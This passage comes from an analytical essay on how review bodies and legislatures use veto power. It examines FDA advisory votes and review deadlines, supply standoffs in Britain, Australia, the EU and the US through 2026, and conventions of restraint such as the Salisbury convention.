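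This imbalance arises mainly because the committees voted yes much more often than no, so it overstates how much more cautious the FDA was than its advisers. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was more restrictive after 23 per cent of favourable votes and less restrictive in 19 per cent of cases. The second figure fits the study's totals if it refers to unfavourable votes. If so, the FDA was only slightly more likely to overrule a yes than a no.

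Zhang and colleagues also used a regression to see which features of a meeting were associated with the FDA disagreeing with its advisory committee. The FDA was more likely to depart from divided votes than from lopsided ones, and from votes about product safety than from votes on new approvals. Media coverage, public speakers and committee members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

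Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the agency had acted in line with 88 per cent of the 298 votes they could compare. For new drugs, however, the direction of disagreement depended on when they checked:

| Committee vote on a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
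|---|---|---|
| In favour, and FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against, and FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that were each replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA had been more cautious in 22 of 30 disagreements, close to the three quarters that Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, it had been more permissive in 20 of 25.

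New evidence may arrive between a committee's vote and a late approval, so a late approval does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. One committee wanted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results were available, and the FDA waited for them. Committees also wanted to see trial results for two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before those trials were finished. The agency seldom called a committee back to review new data. In the eight cases where a committee voted again, the second vote was favourable and the FDA approved the drug.

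Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote by its advisers and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A gap of more than 600 days is expensive for a company. But a drug with weak evidence would probably get a bad vote and a long wait even if the agency ignored its advisers.

The high rate of agreement is open to the same doubt. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA or may only predict the decision it would have made anyway, or that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found only one, by Lavertu and Weimer (2011), that tried to estimate the committees' influence as well as the rate of agreement.

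Lavertu and Weimer modelled both the FDA's choice to consult a committee and its final decision, using data from 1997 to 2006. They found that approval was more likely and faster when a larger share of members voted yes. This is better evidence of influence than a match between votes and decisions. But Forrest and colleagues point out that few of the 15 studies accounted for the clinical evidence behind an approval. Advisers and officials both see that evidence, which could explain why they agree.

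The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while the rate at which the FDA agreed with the committees stayed fairly steady. According to Forrest and colleagues, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. If the FDA stopped consulting committees when it expected unwelcome advice, it has in effect been bypassing them, and the agreement rate overstates their influence. The cost of meetings and the pandemic are other possible reasons for the decline. The agreement rate can also miss some of the committees' influence, because companies that fear a public rejection may strengthen or withdraw weak applications, which leaves no vote to compare with the FDA's decision.

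Officials can also shape the advice through appointments. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which about half of the voting members were temporary. The majority view of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 87.5 per cent of meetings, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 88 meetings are too few to rule out that temporary members side with the agency somewhat more often.

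A more recent panel shows how appointments could inflate the agreement figures. In June 2026, Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported on the membership of a panel about to consider easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel narrowly backed broader use of four of them the next month, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA follows that advice, a simple count will include it as agreement, even though the agency's choice of panel may have helped produce the vote.

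### Deadlines that work against the reviewer

The European Parliament gained from delay because the other side was in a hurry. A 1992 law instead put the FDA, the reviewer, under time pressure. Drug companies began paying fees that funded the agency's reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to review 90 per cent of applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for most others, with the twelve-month limit reduced to ten after 1997. Missing these targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the arrangement made the reviewer less patient.

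*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth month and twelve times the rate in the eighth. Reviews before 1992 showed no such peak.

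For standard drugs, the peak was in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and it moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to ten. This is strong evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, since there is no reason for the drugs to have become ready two months sooner.

It is less certain that the rush made drugs more dangerous. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 per cent later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 per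 cent.

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but replied that the FDA had missed many too, and published the raw data. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could matter a lot.

The 2012 study re-examined the question using 337 drugs and controlled for each drug's disease, priority status and novelty, the company's experience and the year of submission. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

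In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result too, arguing that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they made their own corrections, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, whose record was in question, and the other side was defending its own earlier work. The objection concerns the safety problems and does not undermine the finding about bunching.

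The bias could go either way. Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so more of them may still be waiting as the deadline approaches. That would make approvals just before the deadline look dangerous even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, which may have been the most difficult of all, and including them would hide some of the harm from rushing. If the deadline hurried every review from the start, comparing drugs approved at different times would miss that harm too.

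The studies also cover only drugs that the FDA approved. Carpenter and colleagues note that officials can often meet a deadline by rejecting a drug and sending the work back to the company. If officials reject the riskiest drugs when time runs short, the drugs they approve will look safer than they would if rushing were the deadline's only effect. The data do not show what companies conceded before approval, such as a narrower use or a stronger warning on the label.

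The deadlines may also have weakened other reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before a deadline also appeared less likely to go before a committee, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

Later research looked at deadlines that no law had set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart*, December accounts for 15 per cent of US approvals, almost twice the share of an average month, and Cohen and colleagues link the rush to laxer reviews and more safety problems.

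The holiday calendar has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is, so the explanation that difficult drugs take longer is less convincing here. But officials may not choose at random which files to clear before a holiday. Political interest in faster reviews has continued, though attempts to speed them up have not always succeeded. In *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, Liu (2026) reported in November that the FDA had quietly shelved a fast-review pilot launched by its former head, Marty Makary.

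## Case histories of legislative standoffs

Counts of votes and approval dates mostly cover routine business and include few of the rare disputes in which a legislature blocks something a government cannot do without. Britain in 1909, Australia in 1975 and the United States in 2025 and 2026 all had standoffs over supply, the money a legislature must approve to keep a government operating. The European Parliament's disputes with the European Commission were about who should run the EU's executive. In each case, one side used its power to refuse one thing as leverage to demand another.

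### Britain, 1909–1911

Before 1911 the House of Lords could legally reject any bill, but Barnett notes that by convention it left finance to the elected House of Commons. Lord Lansdowne, who led the Conservative peers, claimed only the power to reject a budget, not to amend one. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he relied on the Commons' own 1689 statement that the Lords must "pass all or reject all".

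An all-or-nothing power gives ministers a reason to put disputed measures into the budget and dare the Lords to reject the whole budget. Lansdowne accused them of doing this. The Lords had rejected a Scottish land valuation bill in 1907 and an alcohol licensing bill in 1908, and the 1909 budget contained provisions on both subjects. If Lansdowne was right, the government was the first to link the issues, but the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, answered that every clause helped to raise revenue.

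On 30 November 1909 the Lords voted by 350 to 75 against giving the budget a second reading. They then passed a motion withholding their consent until the bill had "been submitted to the judgment of the country" (Hansard, 1909). In effect, an unelected chamber was demanding a general election rather than lower taxes.

The Treasury was already collecting most of the new taxes, on the usual assumption that Parliament would make them law by the end of the session. Once the Lords rejected the budget, the Treasury could not make anyone pay. According to Hansard, Asquith told the Commons that the government would have to borrow and that the trades affected were in confusion. But he hoped that little revenue would be lost for good, because people could pay voluntarily and the next Parliament could backdate the taxes. The Lords could therefore embarrass the government for some months without cutting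 off its funds.

Lansdowne offered to co-operate on a revised budget. Asquith refused, because accepting would have conceded that the Lords could amend budgets as well as reject them. He asked the King to dissolve Parliament instead. A company with many more products to submit might resist a review body's modest demand for the same reason.

The Liberals stayed in office after the election of January 1910 but now depended on smaller parties. The Lords let the budget through in April. By then ministers wanted to end the Lords' veto. They fought a second election in December with a secret promise from King George V that, if they won, he would appoint enough new peers to outvote their opponents in the Lords.

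On 10 August 1911 the Lords debated whether to keep resisting the bill to limit their powers. According to Hansard (1911), Lord Morley announced for the government that if the Lords defeated the bill that night, the King would create peers "sufficient in number to guard against any possible combination" of opponents. Lord Willoughby de Broke, who wanted to fight, thought such talk was meant only to frighten the House.

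Others believed the threat and worked out the consequences. One peer who detested the bill pointed out that the chamber already had 600 members and seats for only 275. He also argued that a House packed with new peers would pass self-government for Ireland the next year, whereas the bill would leave the Lords two years to campaign against Irish self-government. Lord Rosebery compared resistance to winning a skirmish on condition that the enemy destroyed the whole army the next day.

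The bill passed by 131 votes to 114, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*, and most of its opponents stayed away. The government's threat to bypass them was credible enough that it never had to carry it out.

The Parliament Act 1911 left the Lords able only to delay most bills. The Commons could override them by passing the same bill in three successive sessions over at least two years, though the delay for money bills was much shorter. In the late 1940s a Labour government wanted to nationalise the steel industry without a two-year wait. According to the teaching site tutor2u, it used the 1911 procedure to pass the Parliament Act 1949 over the Lords' opposition, which halved the delay.

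The Lords might have lost their veto even if they had not rejected the budget. The Commons had already passed a resolution in 1907 in favour of limiting it, and Bercow, in a lecture on the Act, describes a five-year contest that began when the Liberals won their huge majority in 1906. But rejecting a budget let ministers contest the veto on favourable terms.

### Australia, 1975

The Australian constitution lets the Senate reject a supply bill but not amend one that pays for the government's ordinary services. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Senate had never refused to pass such a bill before 1975, and this was thought to have created a convention against doing so.

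Australia's opposition found that it could block supply by postponing debate on it instead of rejecting it. It had tried this in 1974. The Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75* describes an amendment to delay an appropriation bill until the government agreed to face the voters. Gough Whitlam's Labor government expected to lose the vote on the amendment, so it went to an election in May and won.

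In October 1975 the opposition, now under Malcolm Fraser, made the same demand and again deferred the bills. The tactic depended on every opposition senator holding firm, and the government hoped that some would not. On 16 October a critic of the opposition, who had an obvious interest in suggesting disunity, said that certain opposition senators had looked as if they had "the gravest doubts" during the previous day's vote (Historic Hansard, 1975).

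The government had enough money to last until about the end of November. After that, it would have struggled to pay public servants and suppliers, who had no part in the dispute. The opposition also risked voters blaming it for the disruption. Historic Hansard (1975) records that on 30 October the Senate received a petition protesting at the attempt to force an election, but its 182 signatories are too few to show much about public opinion.

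Neither side gave way. On 11 November the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed Whitlam and appointed Fraser as caretaker prime minister, on condition that he obtain supply and call an election. The Senate passed the supply bills that afternoon, and Fraser won the December election by a landslide. Two-player bargaining models leave out the possibility that a third party ends the standoff by removing one of the players.

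Defenders of the Senate and of Kerr point out that the constitution does not forbid the Senate to refuse supply. They add that a government without money cannot govern, so a prime minister who fails to obtain supply must resign or call an election. Kerr gave this reason for the dismissal. In their view, the Senate did not seize power, because the voters decided who would govern.

Critics reply that in Australia the majority in the House of Representatives chooses the government. If the Senate can also bring a government down by withholding money, an opposition that controls the Senate can force an election whenever the polls favour it. Asquith made much the same objection in 1909, when he warned that no government would be safe if the Lords could refer budgets to the people. Critics also object that Kerr acted while the government still had some weeks of funding and did not warn Whitlam.

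Rodan (2026) traces the crisis to two breaches of convention: the Senate blocked supply, and two state governments had filled vacant Labor seats in the Senate with people the party had not chosen, which weakened Labor in a closely divided chamber. *Australian Constitutional Convulsions of 1975* (1979), a legal analysis, separates the question of whether the Senate could legally refuse supply from whether a convention forbade it. The two sides can therefore both be right, one about the law and the other about established practice.

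In a 1977 referendum, Australians changed the constitution so that a vacant Senate seat normally goes to someone from the departed senator's party, but the Senate kept its power over supply. Fraser's parties had won office by using that power, so they had little reason to remove it. The Senate has still never rejected a supply bill outright.

### The European Parliament and the Commission, 1999 and 2004

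The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission by passing a motion of censure. In 1999, passing one required at least 314 votes in favour and two thirds of the votes cast, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. A successful motion removed every Commissioner, and Parliament could not punish only one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that people regard the power as a "nuclear option" and that no motion has ever reached the required majority. In 1997, a motion over the handling of mad cow disease failed by 326 votes to 118, according to Eunews.

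In December 1998, amid allegations of fraud and nepotism, Parliament refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996. Many members wanted two Commissioners, Édith Cresson and Manuel Marín, to go. National governments lobbied to protect them, and European Sources Online reports that less than a quarter of members voted to strip the two of their powers. The censure motion against the whole Commission won much more support. On 14 January 1999, 232 members voted for it, 293 voted against and 27 abstained. It needed 350 of the 525 votes cast to pass.

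A successful motion would also have hurt Parliament. Its members had to choose between leaving the EU without a working executive and seeming to excuse corruption in front of an angry press and public. But the Commission probably suffered more from the uncertainty, since it had lost much of its authority and its critics could try again.

European Voice (1999) reported that the Commission had agreed to an inquiry in return for Parliament's backing. Commission president Jacques Santer had suggested a joint committee, but the Commission then did little to shape it, and Parliament decided the committee's membership and remit. Santer later called his proposal a strategic error, according to the European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)*.

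The inquiry also gave Parliament an indirect way to act against individual Commissioners. The Irish Times' *Allegations against Commission to be investigated by `wise men'* reported that Santer would have to, or at least be expected to, dismiss anyone the inquiry named as seriously culpable. In March the experts reported that Commissioners had failed to supervise their departments, and the whole Commission resigned.

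The European Parliamentary Research Service attributes the Commission's resignation to the "mere threat" of censure. Hansard (1999) records the British prime minister emphasizing instead that the Commission resigned after the experts' report and that Parliament had passed no motion against it. Both accounts make sense if the threat secured the inquiry and the inquiry's findings then made a second motion likely to succeed. In that case the resignation depended partly on persuasion, because a report that cleared the Commissioners would have removed most of the threat's force.

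Five years later Parliament made similar use of its vote on a new Commission, which also covers the whole team. In October 2004 many members objected to Rocco Buttiglione, Italy's nominee for the justice post, because of his remarks about homosexuality and the role of women. The incoming president, José Manuel Barroso, at first stood by him, but withdrew the entire team shortly before a vote he expected to lose. Italy and Latvia replaced their nominees, and Parliament approved the revised team in November.

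This threat was probably easier to make believable than the one in 1999. Rejecting an incoming team would leave the old Commission in office as a caretaker, so members did not have to fear leaving the EU without an executive. The old Commission stayed on in that role for about three weeks.

Parliament kept both powers and gained influence. The European University Institute's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 3)* reports that the Commission came to treat Parliament as a partner equal to the Council. It attributes this partly to the growing use of codecision, a procedure under which a law needs Parliament's agreement, so some of the change would probably have happened without the resignation.

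### US government shutdowns

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block government funding. When funding lapses, the law requires agencies to suspend all but essential work. Many employees stay at home, while others work without pay until the shutdown ends.

Senate Democrats used this power in October 2025 to seek an extension of tax credits that had helped more than 20 million people afford health insurance and were due to expire at the end of the year. Republicans replied that this was a separate matter for another time, according to PBS News.

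The shutdown left millions of people without food aid, grounded flights and forced federal employees to work unpaid (University of Washington, 2025). Democrats wanted to protect many of these people, so they had a strong reason to stop blocking the funding bill. The Trump administration also cancelled projects and tried to fire federal workers to make Democrats relent, according to WHYY's *President Trump signs government funding bill, ending shutdown*.

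On 10 November the Senate voted 60 to 40 to end the shutdown. The Week's *Democrats split as Senate votes to end shutdown* reports that seven Democrats and an allied independent voted with almost all the Republicans. According to Fortune (2025), the eight had concluded that Republicans would not bend. The House agreed 222 to 209, and the shutdown ended after 43 days.

Instead of extending the tax credits, the deal promised Democrats a Senate vote on them, with no guarantee that it would pass. Time reports that the deal also reversed the layoffs made during the shutdown, prevented new ones until the end of January and guaranteed back pay. But most of these concessions only repaired damage from the standoff. States Newsroom's *Three shutdowns later, Trump signs bill that finishes funding the government* (2026) describes the attempt to extend the credits as unsuccessful.

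Earlier blockers had done little better. In 2013 House Republicans helped cause a 16-day shutdown by demanding that Congress delay or defund President Obama's health law, and won only a minor change to the law's income checks on applicants. In 2018–2019 President Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall, but let the government reopen after a 35-day shutdown without getting it. Congress later approved about $1.4 billion for barriers, and he declared a national emergency to take more from other budgets.

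Democrats tried again in 2026, after federal officers shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. A brief partial shutdown ended on 3 February, but the Department of Homeland Security ran out of money on 14 February. Democrats would not fund its immigration agencies without new limits on their agents, including a ban on face masks and a warrant requirement for some arrests.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shutdown barely affected the agencies Senate Democrats wanted to restrain. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Border Patrol already had tens of billions of dollars from a 2025 law, according to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*. They therefore kept working and paying their agents, while the Coast Guard, airport security and the federal disaster agency struggled. *In Two Record-Breaking Shutdowns, Senate Democrats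 Achieve No Policy Wins*, a partisan document from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes Patty Murray, the leading Democrat on the Senate's spending committee, as saying in January, before the shutdown, that it would do nothing to restrain ICE.

In late March the Senate unanimously agreed to fund the department except for the two immigration agencies. House Speaker Mike Johnson held up that bill until Republicans had taken the first step towards funding those agencies through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The department reopened on 30 April, after 76 days.

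In June the Senate passed the reconciliation bill 52–47. The bill gave the two agencies roughly $70 billion, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bill to fund ICE for 3 years*. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the House approved it 214–212, with none of the reforms Democrats wanted.

The bypass also weakened the Democrats' position for later years, because they could no longer use the annual spending bills to threaten the three years of money the bill provided. House Budget Committee chair Jodey Arrington said Republicans were funding three years "so we don't end up here again", according to WNYC's *House passes bill to fund ICE and Border Patrol*. Lisa Murkowski, the only Republican senator to vote against the bill, supported funding the agencies but objected to taking them out of the normal process, The Daily Signal's *Senate Passes Border Funding Megabill* (2026) reports.

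The 60-vote rule has survived, though a simple majority of senators could in practice end it. Trump has pressed Republicans to do so to pass a bill on voter identification. *John Thune Isn’t Bowing to Trump’s Pressure* (Elliott, 2026) described the Senate Republican leader holding out against him in July. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported in August that some senators were putting their positions on the rule in writing.

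Senators may protect the filibuster because they expect to be in the minority again, but this depends on trusting the other party to protect it too. In November, *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster*, published by the conservative outlet Just the News, suggested that Republicans might end the rule within two months because Democrats would not say whether they would keep it.

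Government funding runs out again on 11 December 2026. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that four senators want any short-term deal to restrict spending on the war with Iran. But Rosa DeLauro, the leading Democrat on the House's spending committee, does not support forcing a shutdown.

### What the blocking side won and kept

| Dispute | Main demand | Did the blocking side get it? | What happened to its power |
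|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 1909–1911 | An election before the budget became law | Yes, but the budget then passed | Lost its veto on budgets and kept only a delay on most other bills |
| Australian Senate, 1975 | An election | Yes, after the Governor-General dismissed the government | Unchanged |
| European Parliament, 1999 | Accountability for alleged fraud | Yes, the whole Commission resigned | Unchanged in law, stronger in practice |
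| European Parliament, 2004 | A different nominee | Yes | Unchanged |
| Senate Democrats, 2025 | Extended health insurance tax credits | No, only a promised vote | Unchanged |
| Senate Democrats, 2026 | Limits on immigration agents | No | The 60-vote rule survived, but the majority bypassed it for three years of funding |

Whether legislators won their immediate demand did not determine whether they kept their power to block bills. The Lords got the election they wanted but lost their veto, while Senate Democrats did not win their demand in 2025 and can still block most bills.

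The successful demands were for an election or a change of personnel. A government that expects to win an election can call one without giving up its policy, as Whitlam's did in 1974. American Democrats, by contrast, wanted the majority to enact policies it opposed. It also seems to have mattered whom the standoff hurt. In 1999 the standoff threatened the Commissioners whose conduct was in question, but the 2026 shutdown mostly hurt agencies that Democrats had no dispute with.

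Whether the power to block survived seems to have depended more on how easily the other side could change the rules. Asquith could change them with an ordinary Act once he had the King's promise. An Australian government would need a referendum, and the Commission cannot rewrite the treaties that give Parliament its powers. Senate Republicans could have abolished the 60-vote rule, but reconciliation let them get round it with less harm to themselves.

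Disputes from four countries or institutions are too few to test these explanations, especially since they differ in many ways at once. The table also covers famous cases and omits disputes that ended quietly, so it cannot show how often blocking works. No one can know whether the Lords would have kept their veto if they had passed the 1909 budget.

The cases are also an imperfect guide to review bodies inside companies. Asquith needed two elections and a promise from the King to overcome the Lords, whereas a chief executive may be able to disband an ethics board in an afternoon. A company's reviewers probably could not hold out as long as these legislators did unless their charter or the law made them equally hard to remove.

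## Conventions that restrain the use of a veto

The House of Lords lost its veto after using it against the 1909 budget. A body can try to avoid such a loss by leaving a lawful power unused, and if its members do so for long enough, their restraint may become a convention. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the Duke of Wellington urged his fellow peers to pass bills he disliked, such as the repeal of tariffs on imported grain. According to a historian quoted in *The Salisbury Doctrine* (Dymond and Deadman, 2006), the reasoning was that the Lords had to save their powers for "some great occasion".

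A body may hold back from using a power because its members fear losing it, because they believe the other side has a better right to decide, or because they expect to need the same forbearance themselves one day, as in models of repeated bargaining. These motives are hard to tell apart when the body gives up little by holding back. The last two matter more when it could use its power and win, probably without being punished.

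### The Salisbury convention

After the 1945 election, Labour had a large majority in the Commons but only 16 members in the Lords, where the Conservatives had about 400. Viscount Cranborne, who led the Conservative peers, could have delayed Labour's major bills by two years. He told the Lords that voters had elected Labour knowing what it proposed, and that it would be "constitutionally wrong" for the House to oppose those proposals. His peers let through nationalisation bills they "cordially disliked" and tried to improve the details. The Salisbury convention is named after Cranborne's later title, Marquess of Salisbury.

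According to Dymond and Deadman, the idea came from Cranborne's grandfather, an earlier Marquess of Salisbury, who had used it to justify blocking bills. From 1868 he argued that the Lords should obey the nation but not the Commons, so they could refuse an important bill until an election showed what voters wanted. Cranborne's version kept part of this freedom by reserving his party's "full liberty of action" on anything Labour had left out of its manifesto.

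Viscount Addison, Labour's leader in the Lords, rejected that part of the argument in 1948 when he presented what became the Parliament Act 1949. He said elected representatives, not an unelected House, should decide what Parliament dealt with. Cranborne, by then Lord Salisbury, defended the two-year delay but conceded that a second chamber that abused it "would sign its own death warrant". The Lords lost the two-year delay despite three years of restraint, because ministers doubted that the House would show the same restraint over the steel bill, although the 1945 manifesto had promised to nationalise the industry.

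In 2006 a committee of both Houses wrote the convention down, and the UK Government's *Government Response to the Joint Committee on Conventions' Report of Session 2005-06* (2006) reproduces the wording. When a bill carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto, the Lords give it a second reading, the vote on its general principle. They do not pass "wrecking amendments" that change what the manifesto intended, and they return the bill to the Commons in reasonable time. The committee declined to define a manifesto bill or a reasonable time, to keep the rules "flexible and unenforceable". It also said the courts had no role in judging breaches.

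Ministers had argued that the Lords could delay a government's whole programme to fight one measure, or threaten to do so to stop ministers from introducing it. The imaginary software board used much the same tactic when it refused the basic system behind three later products. The committee's report did not seem to address this argument, but the government took the report to imply that such a delay would breach the separate convention on reasonable time.

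The convention's vague wording left room for dispute over which governments it protects. In 2017 Evans, the Conservative leader of the Lords, argued in *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* that it protected her party's minority government, and noted that Labour had taken the same view when in power. Labour, by then in opposition, thought this "far from clear". Public Law for Everyone's *Does the Salisbury convention apply during a hung Parliament?* (2017) also argued that it did not protect a minority government, since it depends on voters having endorsed the manifesto. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* concluded that it does not strictly cover a coalition agreement either, because voters have not endorsed the agreement at an election.

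The Liberal Democrats deny that the convention binds them. Their leader in the Lords pointed out, in evidence published alongside Evans's, that the 1945 understanding was between the other two parties. He also noted that the Lords endorsed the 2006 report in January 2007 and two months later blocked a government bill to hold some fraud trials without a jury. Labour's manifesto had promised reform in this area, but opponents said the promise was too vague to count.

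The convention may not protect even a specific manifesto promise. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised workers protection from unfair dismissal from their first day in a job. Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025) records a minister complaining that the Lords had repeatedly voted against this. HRreview's *Government vows to force Employment Rights Bill into law over Christmas* reports that peers defeated the government again after it had retreated from the pledge, this time over compensation. Brightmine's *Employment Rights Bill clears Lords* (2025) says the final law makes new employees wait six months for protection. Because the bill passed, defenders of the peers can say that they kept to the convention, even though the pledge did not survive.

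### The tax-credits vote of 2015

Ministers fill in the details of many Acts by making regulations. The Parliament Acts do not let the Commons override the Lords on these regulations, so the Lords have a full veto over many of them. By convention they hardly ever use it. The UK Government's *Strathclyde Review* (2015) lists only four uses between 1968 and 2012.

In October 2015 the Conservative government asked Parliament to approve regulations cutting tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and families with children. The House of Lords voted 310 to 99 against rejecting the regulations outright, then 289 to 272 not to consider them until ministers presented a plan to protect existing claimants for at least three years. The Lords had never passed such a motion before. It let them avoid formally using their veto, but the cuts still could not take effect unless the government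 changed its policy.

*How the Strathclyde review could empower the government* (Blackwell, 2015) reports that the government abandoned the cuts the next month. Some Conservative MPs also disliked the cuts, so the Lords' opposition may not have been the only reason.

The 2006 committee had tried to define when peers might properly reject regulations, such as when ministers use them for matters that normally belong in an Act. Otherwise, it said, opposition parties should not defeat regulations "simply because they disagree" with them. Labour's leader in the Lords insisted that the peers had stayed within the conventions and had only asked the government to reconsider. Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords whom the prime minister had asked to review the matter, thought the convention had become so flexible that it was "barely a convention at all".

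Labour's leader also recalled that peers had been threatened with suspension, abolition and 150 new Conservative members. Strathclyde recommended a milder measure, a law allowing the Commons to override the Lords by voting a second time. Ministers agreed with him in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Strathclyde Review* (2016) but chose not to legislate yet, saying they would if the Lords made it necessary.

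Strathclyde's proposal might not have weakened the Lords. In 2000 a royal commission had proposed something similar and argued that a weaker formal power would give the chamber more influence. A veto that peers hardly dare to use is a poor threat, but ministers would have to take seriously a delay that peers could impose without causing a constitutional crisis. Blackwell took the opposite view, that government departments pay attention to the Lords' committees because of the veto. The two sides disagreed partly about whether officials worry more about rare but fatal defeats or frequent ones that they can reverse, and neither offered much evidence on that.

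### The assisted dying bill

Peers have more freedom when a bill was not in any party's manifesto. In October 2024 Kim Leadbeater, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to end their lives. The government stayed neutral. The Commons passed the bill in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291.

The assisted dying bill attracted more than 1,200 amendments in the Lords, which is thought to be a record, according to the Associated Press. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* says that peers spent 14 days debating it in committee before it ran out of time at the end of the session. They last debated it on 24 April 2026 and never voted it down. Two thirds of the peers who spoke when it first arrived were against it, but according to Prospect's *The Insider*, its opponents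 thought that rejecting it outright would be an unwise provocation, and as in 2015, they chose a less conspicuous method that had much the same effect.

Public Law for Everyone's *The fall of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) points out that the Salisbury convention could not apply, because the bill was neither a manifesto promise nor a government bill. Lord Falconer, its sponsor in the Lords, replied that parties leave questions of conscience to individual members, so a bill like this could never be in a manifesto. If he is right, the convention does not protect bills on some of the questions voters care about most.

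MPs disagreed about whether the peers had done anything improper. Parallel Parliament's *Progression of Bills through Parliament Debate* (2026) records one MP accusing seven peers of destroying the self-restraint on which the Lords depends, and another answering that nobody had breached a convention, since ministers had been neutral throughout. LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026) suggests that many of the blocking peers' supporters judged restraint according to the bill, since it noted that they had earlier said it would be wrong to block the Conservatives' Rwanda bill, which was not in a manifesto either.

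MPs could still override the peers by passing an identical bill in the next session, because running out of time in the Lords counts as rejection under the Parliament Act (England and Fox, 2026, *The assisted dying bill*). Nobody had ever used the Act for a backbencher's bill. Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, reintroduced the assisted dying bill, but the Commons itself rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

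The bill received 44 fewer votes in favour than in 2025, and five fewer against. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, counted more than 50 Labour MPs who did not vote, up from around 20. The delay may have given supporters time for second thoughts, which defenders of the Lords say is its purpose. The bypass may also have lost the bill some votes, because the second bill had to be identical to the first and MPs who wanted stronger safeguards could only suggest them to the Lords.

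The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* describes a February Commons motion in which MPs said that filibustering a bill in the Lords would strengthen the case for abolishing the chamber. That case became harder to make after the elected Commons rejected the same bill.

### Supply in Australia since 1975

The Australian Senate has not blocked supply since the crisis of 1975. For much of that time, an opposition would have needed votes from smaller parties to do so. One of the most important of these, the Australian Democrats, had a policy of never blocking supply, so the main parties' restraint was not often tested.

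In June 2014, Labor and the Greens together had a majority in the Australian Senate, the government's first budget was unpopular, and Labor was ahead in the polls. Labor still said it would not block supply, and the bills passed.

Labor had reasons beyond fear of voters not to block supply in 2014. The party that blocked supply in 1975 won the following election by a landslide, and polls in 2014 suggested that Labor might have won too. But Labor had condemned the events of 1975 for almost four decades and would have looked hypocritical if it had done the same. It could also expect to govern again without controlling the Senate, and would then want its opponents to show the same restraint.

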